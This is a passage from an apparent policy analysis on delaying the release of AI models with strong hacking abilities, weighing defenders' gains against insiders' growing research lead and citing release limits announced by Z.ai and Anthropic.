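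Delays can also lengthen the insiders' lead, since the developer and its partners keep using the model while everyone else waits. In the earlier example, extending the delay from three months to six raises the defenders' chance of success only from 89% to 93%. If AI has doubled the insiders' research speed, they make six months of progress at the old rate during those three extra months. A short delay with a fixed end is therefore easier to justify than an open-ended one. Z.ai announced a limit of two weeks. Anthropic has restricted its models' strongest hacking abilities since April, and tied their wider release to better safeguards rather than to a date.
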